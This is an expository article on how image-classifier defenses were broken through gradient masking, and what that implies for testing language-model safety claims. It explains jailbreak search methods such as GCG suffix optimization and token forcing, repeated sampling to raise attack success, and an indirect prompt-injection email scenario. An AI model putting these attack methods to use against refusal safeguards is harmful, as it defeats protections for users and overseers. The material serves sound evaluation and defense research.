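# What broken image-classifier defenses teach about testing language model safety claims

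## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. A change too small for a person to notice could switch the label, and pictures altered to mislead one network often misled others with a different number of layers or different training data. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after the researchers added faint computed noise.

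Researchers responded with hundreds of defended classifiers, and their papers usually reported how often the classifier still returned the right label under attack. From 2017 to 2020, other researchers attacked many of the same classifiers with better methods. Most of the reported accuracies they checked fell, some to zero.

Developers of large language models now publish the same kind of figure. They train a model to decline harmful requests, have people or programs try to get around the training, and report how often the attempts worked. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this newer work risks repeating the older cycle of flawed defenses and later corrections.

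### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker who is allowed to do anything, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense. They point out that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would.

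An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a malware scanner, the only error that matters much is classifying a malicious file as harmless.

What the attacker may do is usually a limit on the size of the change. Digital pictures commonly store the brightness of each pixel, in each of three colors, as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common limit in this research lets the attacker raise or lower every one of those numbers by at most 8, or 8/255 (about 3%) of the full range. In symbols, if $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep

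$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255,$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. The pictures that satisfy this condition form a norm ball around $x$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives 8/255 as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes on which much of this research runs. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and each may take up to 17 values within the limit, so one ball can hold about $10^{3780}$ pictures. Nobody can try them all.

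The norm ball is a rough stand-in for "a change nobody would notice". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but can change many of the pixel values by far more than 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not face this limit, but they defend it on the grounds that a model that fails even inside the ball will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. They also argue that a successful attack that exceeds the limit may be worth knowing about but does not refute a claim of robustness within it.

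The last component is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vision researchers mostly assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

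### How an attack searches

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on a public leaderboard at the 8/255 limit labels 93.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% against a fixed group of four attacks. So for about 18 in every 100 test pictures, the classifier labeled the original correctly, but at least one of the four attacks found a permitted change that made it wrong.

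The quantity that everyone would like to know is the worst-case error,

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y]\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. The term in brackets equals 1 if at least one picture in the ball gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the average over pictures. The maximum is generally intractable to compute for networks of realistic size, so researchers search for it with methods called attacks.

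The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test. It repeats a single update:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture.
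- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. For each of the picture's numbers it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly.
- The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so that every number with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Under a per-pixel limit this is the steepest way to climb, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out.
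- $\alpha$ is the step size, often 2/255. Four steps in one direction then reach the edge of the ball.
- $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns the picture to the ball $B$ by clipping. Suppose a pixel began at 100, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and now stands at 107. A step of 2 would take it to 109, and the projection sets it back to 108.

The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes perhaps a hundred or a thousand steps, and can restart from other random points. It succeeds on a picture as soon as it finds a point that the classifier labels wrongly.

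PGD follows the local gradient to increase the loss, so it could stop at a low local maximum and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained on attacks. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. This is good evidence about the networks they examined, but much weaker evidence about a defense whose design changes the gradients.

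### Refusals in the same terms

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably refuse requests. Refusal training is additional training (fine-tuning) that teaches it to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes it comply with one anyway. Mucsányi and colleagues fit jailbreaks into the same scheme. The attacker wants information on immoral or illegal topics, may send any prompt, and sees only the model's answers. This describes a black-box attacker using a company's chat service, while someone who has downloaded the model's weights is a white-box attacker. The large difference from vision is that no norm ball limits the permitted inputs.

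Prompt injection has a different victim. Suppose a model handles a person's email, and a stranger sends that person a message with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. The stranger wants the model to act against its own user's wishes, but never talks to it directly. This is indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers both the direct and indirect kinds. According to the OECD, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as the vision researchers did.

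The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden result. For jailbreaks, a test case is normally one harmful request. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success. A low attack success rate, like a high robust accuracy, means that someone searched for failures and found few.

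### What a failed attack is worth

One successful attack disproves the claim that no adversarial example exists within the limit for a given input. Anyone can verify the attack by checking that the change to the picture stays within the limit and that the classifier mislabels the result. A failed attack is harder to interpret. There may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the search may have missed one.

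Ordinary accuracy testing measures a classifier's average error on a random sample of pictures. That figure may be higher or lower than the true error, and a larger sample brings it closer. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that error measured with an attack can only be too low, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples, and that testing more pictures does not correct this. They call the gap between the measured and true error the model's obscurity to that attack. Since nobody can compute this gap directly, they suggest asking of any test whether it would have detected adversarial inputs if there had been any.

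Random testing is a poor substitute for a determined attacker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed.

Attacks thus bound the worst-case error from below. A bound from above takes a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given picture can alter its label. For a fixed test set,

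$$\text{error found by attacks} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \text{error not ruled out by certificates}.$$

When robustness is stated as accuracy, attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report a case in which the two nearly meet. For one classifier of handwritten digits, a proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within that 0.64-point gap. Such cases are rare because verifying even a modest network often takes more computing power than is available. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds with no proven lower bound.

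### Several attacks on the same input

The ceiling on robust accuracy also depends on how a tester combines the results of different attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 40 of them. Attack B fools it on 35, but 25 of those are pictures where A also succeeded, so B adds 10. Attack C fools it on 30 and adds 5. Together the three attacks fool the classifier on 55 pictures, so robust accuracy is 45%.

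A tester who reported only the strongest single attack would have written 60%. That figure assumes an attacker who must choose one method in advance and use it on every picture, and real attackers do not work under that rule. The correct calculation takes the worst case for each picture first and averages afterwards:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; \mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y],$$

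where $a$ runs over the attacks. The separate totals of 40, 35 and 30 do not determine the answer. Depending on the overlap, they are compatible with any robust accuracy from 60% down to zero, so a tester has to keep the result for every picture.

Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 2019. Its accuracy was about 59%, 34%, 31% and 64% under the separate attacks, and 29% when a picture counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all four. The paper that proposed the defense had reported 58.6%. The strongest single attack accounted for most of the drop, and combining it with the others lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

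An attacker can also repeat the same attack on a language model and get a different answer, because the model draws its answers partly at random. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of tries per case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a request succeeds on 1% of tries, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, without a jailbreak. They sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model from single answers, using a somewhat different judge.

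### The argument behind a robustness claim

Most claims of robustness come down to one inference: the tests found few failures, so the model is robust. It needs four premises.

1. The search was strong. If permitted inputs that break the model existed, these attacks would probably have found them.
2. The test judged success correctly. What it counted as a failure was one, and it overlooked none.
3. The test cases were representative of the inputs or requests that the claim covers.
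4. The threat model fits the use. Real attackers want, know and can do no more than the test assumed.

If the first premise is false, the model always looks safer than it is. If the second or third is false, the error can go either way. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found some requests that no reasonable policy would forbid among the 160 in the Llama experiment, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities. Answering such requests makes a model look unsafe when it isn't, and a list that omits the most dangerous requests could make an unsafe model look safe. If the fourth premise is false, the reported number may be accurate but irrelevant, as when a company tests a model only through its chat service and then releases the weights.

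In vision, the second premise is easy to check because the test pictures come with correct labels, and a program only has to compare them with the classifier's answers. Shared test sets largely satisfy the third, and researchers agreed to study norm balls while admitting that real attackers face other limits. The disputes of 2017 to 2020 were therefore mostly about the strength of the search. A claim about refusals depends on all four premises. The next sections examine them, beginning with the search and the defenses that defeated it by disrupting the gradients PGD depends on.

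## Image defenses that hid their gradients

Projected gradient descent cannot search well for adversarial examples if a defense makes the gradient zero, random or wrong. The attack then finds few of them inside the norm ball, so the classifier's measured robust accuracy is high even if many exist.

Researchers already called this effect gradient masking when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described a common special case. Gradients are obfuscated when a defense's design makes masking unavoidable, as opposed to when a network happens to learn misleading gradients during training. Some designers did this on purpose and others without noticing. Athalye and colleagues identified three kinds of obfuscated gradients, developed a way around each, and tested these techniques on defenses from a single conference.

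### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because some step of the defense has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value, scaled to between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, while raising it just past 0.7 adds a seventh one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so PGD can't use it to find an attack. A change of 8/255, about 0.03, can still push a value across a threshold and change the row.

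Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use fresh randomness on every input. One such defense takes a picture 299 pixels wide, resizes it to a random width of up to 330 pixels, and randomly pads it to 331. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the gradient for the next.

Defenses that run a network many times in a loop cause vanishing and exploding gradients. Before classifying an input, PixelDefend nudges it toward a picture to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. To differentiate through the loop, an attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all its steps. The product of a hundred factors is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1, and neither gives a usable gradient.

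### Three remedies

Many of these defenses have the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ processes the picture and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The classifier's own gradient, on the right, is fine, and the trouble lies in $J_g$. But the processing has to leave the picture recognizable, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore substitute the derivative of the identity function, which is the identity matrix:

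$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the real defense forward, then computes the gradient as though the processing had left the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The approximation needs some justification, because two functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. A fine staircase along a diagonal line, for example, has zero slope on every stair but rises one unit for each unit traveled horizontally. BPDA uses the slope of the diagonal, which is what matters to an attacker whose moves are longer than a stair.

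If $g$ is not close to the identity, any smooth function that resembles the troublesome layer may do. For threshold $k$ out of $l$ in thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The substitution belongs on the backward pass only. When they also used a stand-in on the forward pass, so that the attack no longer ran the real defense, it failed completely against PixelDefend and became many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Even done properly, BPDA often needs more steps than usual, because each step is slightly off.

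Against randomness, the remedy is to attack the defense's average behavior. If $t$ is the random transformation, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The first step holds because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, and the second estimates that average from $n$ random draws. The random error shrinks as one over the square root of $n$, so a hundred draws give about a tenth of the error of one. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The researchers who proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible".

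The third remedy, for loops, is a change of variables. Suppose the attacker can find a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Writing the picture as $x = h(z)$ gives

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The loop drops out, and the attacker searches over $z$ instead of over pixels. Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits, shows how this works. It contains a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit, and it replaces each input with the closest picture that $G$ can produce. A perfect version would leave any output of $G$ alone, so the attacker can take $h = G$ and minimize

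$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; c\,L(f(G(z)), y).$$

The first term keeps the new picture near the original, the second pushes the classifier toward a wrong label, and $c$ sets the balance.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the accuracy of each under attack, with changes to the images kept within the limit its own developers chose. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

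| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Pictures | Earlier result | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | No attack evaded it | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | One-step attack only | 0% |
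| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 96% | 55% |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists the first six defenses as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. Accuracy of 9% or 5% is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, in the second row, differs from the others because it is a method for detecting adversarial examples, based on how far a picture lies from its neighbors inside the network. Its developers did not intend it as a defense, but they had tried to evade it and failed. Without trying to evade the detector, Athalye and colleagues generated adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of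 unaltered pictures.

The change of variables failed against the real Defense-GAN. That defense uses gradient descent to look for the nearest picture $G$ can produce, but the search does not land exactly, and the small displacement was enough to undo the attack. The 55% came from BPDA. In a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues reduced accuracy to 3% within the same limit. They also searched over $z$, but they averaged the loss over small random displacements of $G(z)$, which probably helped the result survive the defense's imprecise search.

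One of the six complete breaks was partly a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the attackers had tested a faulty copy of this defense, which switches off neurons at random. The copy left out a step in which the real defense averages its answer over many runs. Against the correct version, the published attack mostly failed, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon, who had proposed the defense, and Carlini, who had written the faulty copy, then took gradients from the network without pruning while running the pruned network forward. This use of BPDA brought accuracy down to 0.1%. The attackers had been right that the defense could be broken, but their original evidence was faulty, and the error was found only because both teams had released their code.

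The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both train the classifier on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015, close to the 16% its developers had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding, which obfuscates gradients, to adversarial training did not help. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80% but fell to 30% when retested, while adversarial training alone gave about 50%.

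### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion at the same time with an attack that needs no derivatives. It picks a random list $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each pixel value, moves the picture a short distance $\delta$ along $v$ and the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + \delta v) - L(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\; v.$$

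Averaging this over many choices of $v$ estimates the direction of ascent. Because the method measures the change over a finite distance, it can still find a direction on a flat step, where PGD has no gradient to follow. It needs far more evaluations than PGD. The method reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10%, from 75% under a one-step attack prepared on the undefended network. On ImageNet, accuracy after JPEG compression, one of the input transformations above, fell from 15% to 0%.

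They also examined a denoising network that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they faced. Its "white-box" test had used adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, and so had ignored the denoiser's gradients. When they replicated this test on ImageNet, the defense kept 75% accuracy. The denoiser is differentiable, so they then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

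Adversarial training behaved differently. The gradient-free attack did slightly worse than PGD, leaving the network at 51% accuracy rather than 47%, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. Because the two attacks search very differently, finding nearly the same failures is better evidence than either gives alone, though Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

### Five warning signs

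A tester can often notice obfuscated gradients before finding an attack that works. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms. Most of them rest on the reasoning that an attacker with more options should never do worse, so if a stronger attack succeeds less often than a weaker one, the stronger attack is failing.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps with access to the weights should find at least as much as a single step. If they find less, the search has probably stuck at a local maximum.
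2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker has the gradient as an extra, so if the attack does worse, the gradient is misleading. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign in its developers' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% on adversarial examples borrowed from another network.
3. An attack without any limit on changes does not reach 100% success. No classifier can withstand an unlimited attacker, so any remaining accuracy must come from a failure of the search. Against Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack had caused errors on at most 30% of pictures.
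4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 or so random points in the ball is a very inefficient search, and a working gradient should outdo it.
5. A larger limit does not raise the success rate. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so every earlier success remains available. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, observed irregular results of this sort in one of its networks.

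Each sign is evidence of a failed attack. The absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the gradients are sound, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of all five as proof. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample called parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five signs.

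Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the plain network scored 50.9% and one version with noise scored 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, that version's score fell to 44.5%. In all sixteen of their comparisons, across two types of network and two perturbation limits, the noise appeared to help against plain PGD but hurt once they averaged the gradients.

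Their results also suggest why the checklist missed it. The checklist looks for cases where a weaker attack beats a stronger one, and noise that weakens all attacks somewhat can leave their order unchanged. In the example above, the noisy network kept 71.2% accuracy under a one-step attack and 60.6% under PGD, so the iterative attack was still stronger. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checks, but acknowledge that even this may miss some cases.

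*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector does not have obfuscated gradients, partly because white-box attacks did more damage than examples transferred from other models. It leaves for future work black-box attacks that query the detector directly. If the black-box attack is weak, white-box attacks can do more damage even when gradients are obfuscated.

### A network built to invalidate gradients

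Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew the work on obfuscated gradients and set out to go further. Adversarial examples seemed impossible to eliminate, so they tried to make them impossible to find. Their network, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the $k$ largest outputs $y_j$ of each layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

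In the most robust version, $k$ is a tenth of the layer. Suppose the last winning neuron has an output of 3.01 and the next neuron has an output of 3.00. A tiny change to the picture can reverse their order, which removes the first neuron's contribution to the next layer and adds the second's in full. The next layer's outputs then jump too, which may change its winners. Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail here because they knew of no smooth approximation, and because the errors in any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

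They reported that with ordinary training, their network had a robust accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for a standard network. With adversarial training, their network reached 50.0% (50.7% in the 2019 version of the paper), compared with 43.6% for a standard network. They also checked for the second warning sign and did not find it, since examples transferred from other networks did less damage than white-box attacks.

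Tramèr and colleagues, who broke this network and twelve other defenses in 2020, objected to that check because a transferred example works well only if the two networks are very similar. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. So they plotted the classifier's margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, while moving an image in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The margin changed in steps, staying roughly constant between jumps. A gradient gives the slope of the current step but no information about the jumps, where the label can change.

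Their answer was to climb a smoothed version of the loss,

$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[L(f(x+\delta), y)\big], \qquad \sigma = 8/255.$$

This is the average loss over random perturbations $\delta$ of the picture, and it has a meaningful slope even when $L$ is a step function. Attacks on random defenses use similar averaging, but here the network is deterministic and the attacker supplies the randomness. They estimated the slope at each of 100 steps from 20,000 perturbations, taken in pairs $\delta$ and $-\delta$, for a total of about two million evaluations per picture. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The defense had thus removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training gives a standard network.

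### The same fault in newer defenses

A defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked more promising in 2024. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, makes predictions from several layers of a network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class instead of the mean. The defense did well against the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein had assembled. Its gradients even looked meaningful to people, which seemed to rule out gradient masking. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed at "cat" drew something with the features of a cat.

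Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking anyway. They rebuilt the attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 test pictures at the 8/255 limit:

| Attack, each row adding to the one before from PGD onward | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The four standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
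| Gradients from a copy with the mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 by removing one component from the gradient computation, much as attacks did in 2018. They needed no new techniques.

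They also tested the original attack by giving the defended network a new final layer, trained so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one for every picture, but the original attack did so for only 60% of them. This test directly checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples, as Uesato and colleagues had recommended, without relying on a list of symptoms.

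The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, discovered the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

The longest-running dispute concerns diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defense adds noise to an input and has the model remove it before classification, which combines randomness with a long computation. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the best-known version, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, but a later test with full, averaged gradients put it at about 46.84%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most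 developers of such defenses had regarded BPDA as the strongest white-box attack available. BPDA was a poor choice here because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains, the identity function is a fair stand-in for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a picture, but a diffusion model substantially changes even clean pictures.

Averaging, a remedy from 2018, can itself become a weak attack that makes a defense look stronger than it is when testers apply it by rote. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging over all the random outcomes can mislead the attack, so they target only the vulnerable ones. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu conclude that the defense collapses once a tester computes the gradients accurately and allows for an attacker who submits the same picture more than once.

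Masking can also arise without any defense. The ordinary ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* were often so confident that the computer rounded their gradients to exactly zero. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace vanishing gradients to the networks' all-or-nothing signals and conclude that earlier tests significantly overestimated the networks' robustness.

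Some defenses that process their input don't fail this way. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defenses that compress a picture and reconstruct it before classification. One held up only against attacks that used its own gradients and failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used better stand-ins for those gradients. Another, which reconstructs pictures with more realistic detail, kept most of its accuracy under all the attacks, and PGD with the true gradients was the most effective attack or close to it. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual, a stand-in sometimes beat the true gradients, which suggests some gradient masking in this defense too.

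## Weak search and misleading losses in language model tests

A language model with ordinary refusal training has no step like the resizing or purification that defeated PGD on images, and an attacker who has the weights can compute its gradients exactly. Gradient attacks on such models still often fail, partly because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, while the smallest possible change to text is a whole token. The other reason is that most attacks minimize a loss that poorly measures whether the model complies. Either problem can make a model look robust in a test, much as masked gradients did for image classifiers.

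### Searching over tokens

Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries for Llama 2. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most gradient attacks leave the harmful request unchanged and add a suffix of about 20 tokens. Searching for a suffix is harder than searching a CIFAR-10 norm ball, even though there are only about $10^{90}$ suffixes and the ball contains $10^{3780}$ images. PGD can change every pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but the smallest change to a suffix replaces a whole token, which may change the loss a lot.

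The standard method is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It represents the token at each position as a vector $e$ with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. With $g = \nabla_e L$, replacing token $a$ by token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g_b - g_a.$$

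One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. But the estimate uses the slope at the current token to guess the loss at a different one, so it is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist:

1. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
2. Draw 512 random swaps from this shortlist, each replacing one token.
3. Run the model on all 512 candidates to get their true losses.
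4. Keep the best candidate and start again, for 500 steps.

GCG takes 256,000 forward passes for a single request, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, while PGD needs about one per step. Even with that many passes, each step of GCG tries fewer than one in a thousand of the 640,000 possible swaps.

Search works better when it checks the true losses. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, produce specified harmful strings. Two earlier methods that treat the choice of tokens as continuous never succeeded. AutoPrompt, which resembles GCG but considers swaps at only one position per step, succeeded on 25% of the strings, and GCG succeeded on 88%.

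GCG often misses suffixes that would work. On Llama 2, suffixes optimized separately for each request worked on 56% of requests, while a single suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, but an attacker who can optimize a suffix for each request could also have used the shared one. Many of the failures in the first test therefore probably happened because the search missed a suffix that worked. Model size is another obstacle. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) presents the first successful use of GCG on a model with 20 billion parameters, though AI agents have since designed stronger search algorithms.

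### What the loss rewards

GCG minimizes

$$L(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request with its suffix and $y^*$ is a fixed, agreeable opening that usually begins with "Sure, here is" and restates the request. Researchers call this token forcing. The idea is that a model that has started to agree will usually carry on. The target restates the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone more likely simply by changing the subject.

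The attacker actually cares about the probability of a harmful answer. If $A$ is the event that the response starts with the chosen opening, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A)\,P(\text{harm} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A).$$

The loss depends only on $P(A)$, so a search can push $P(A)$ close to 1 and still fail if the model refuses after writing $A$. The loss also does not reward prompts that produce a harmful answer with a different opening.

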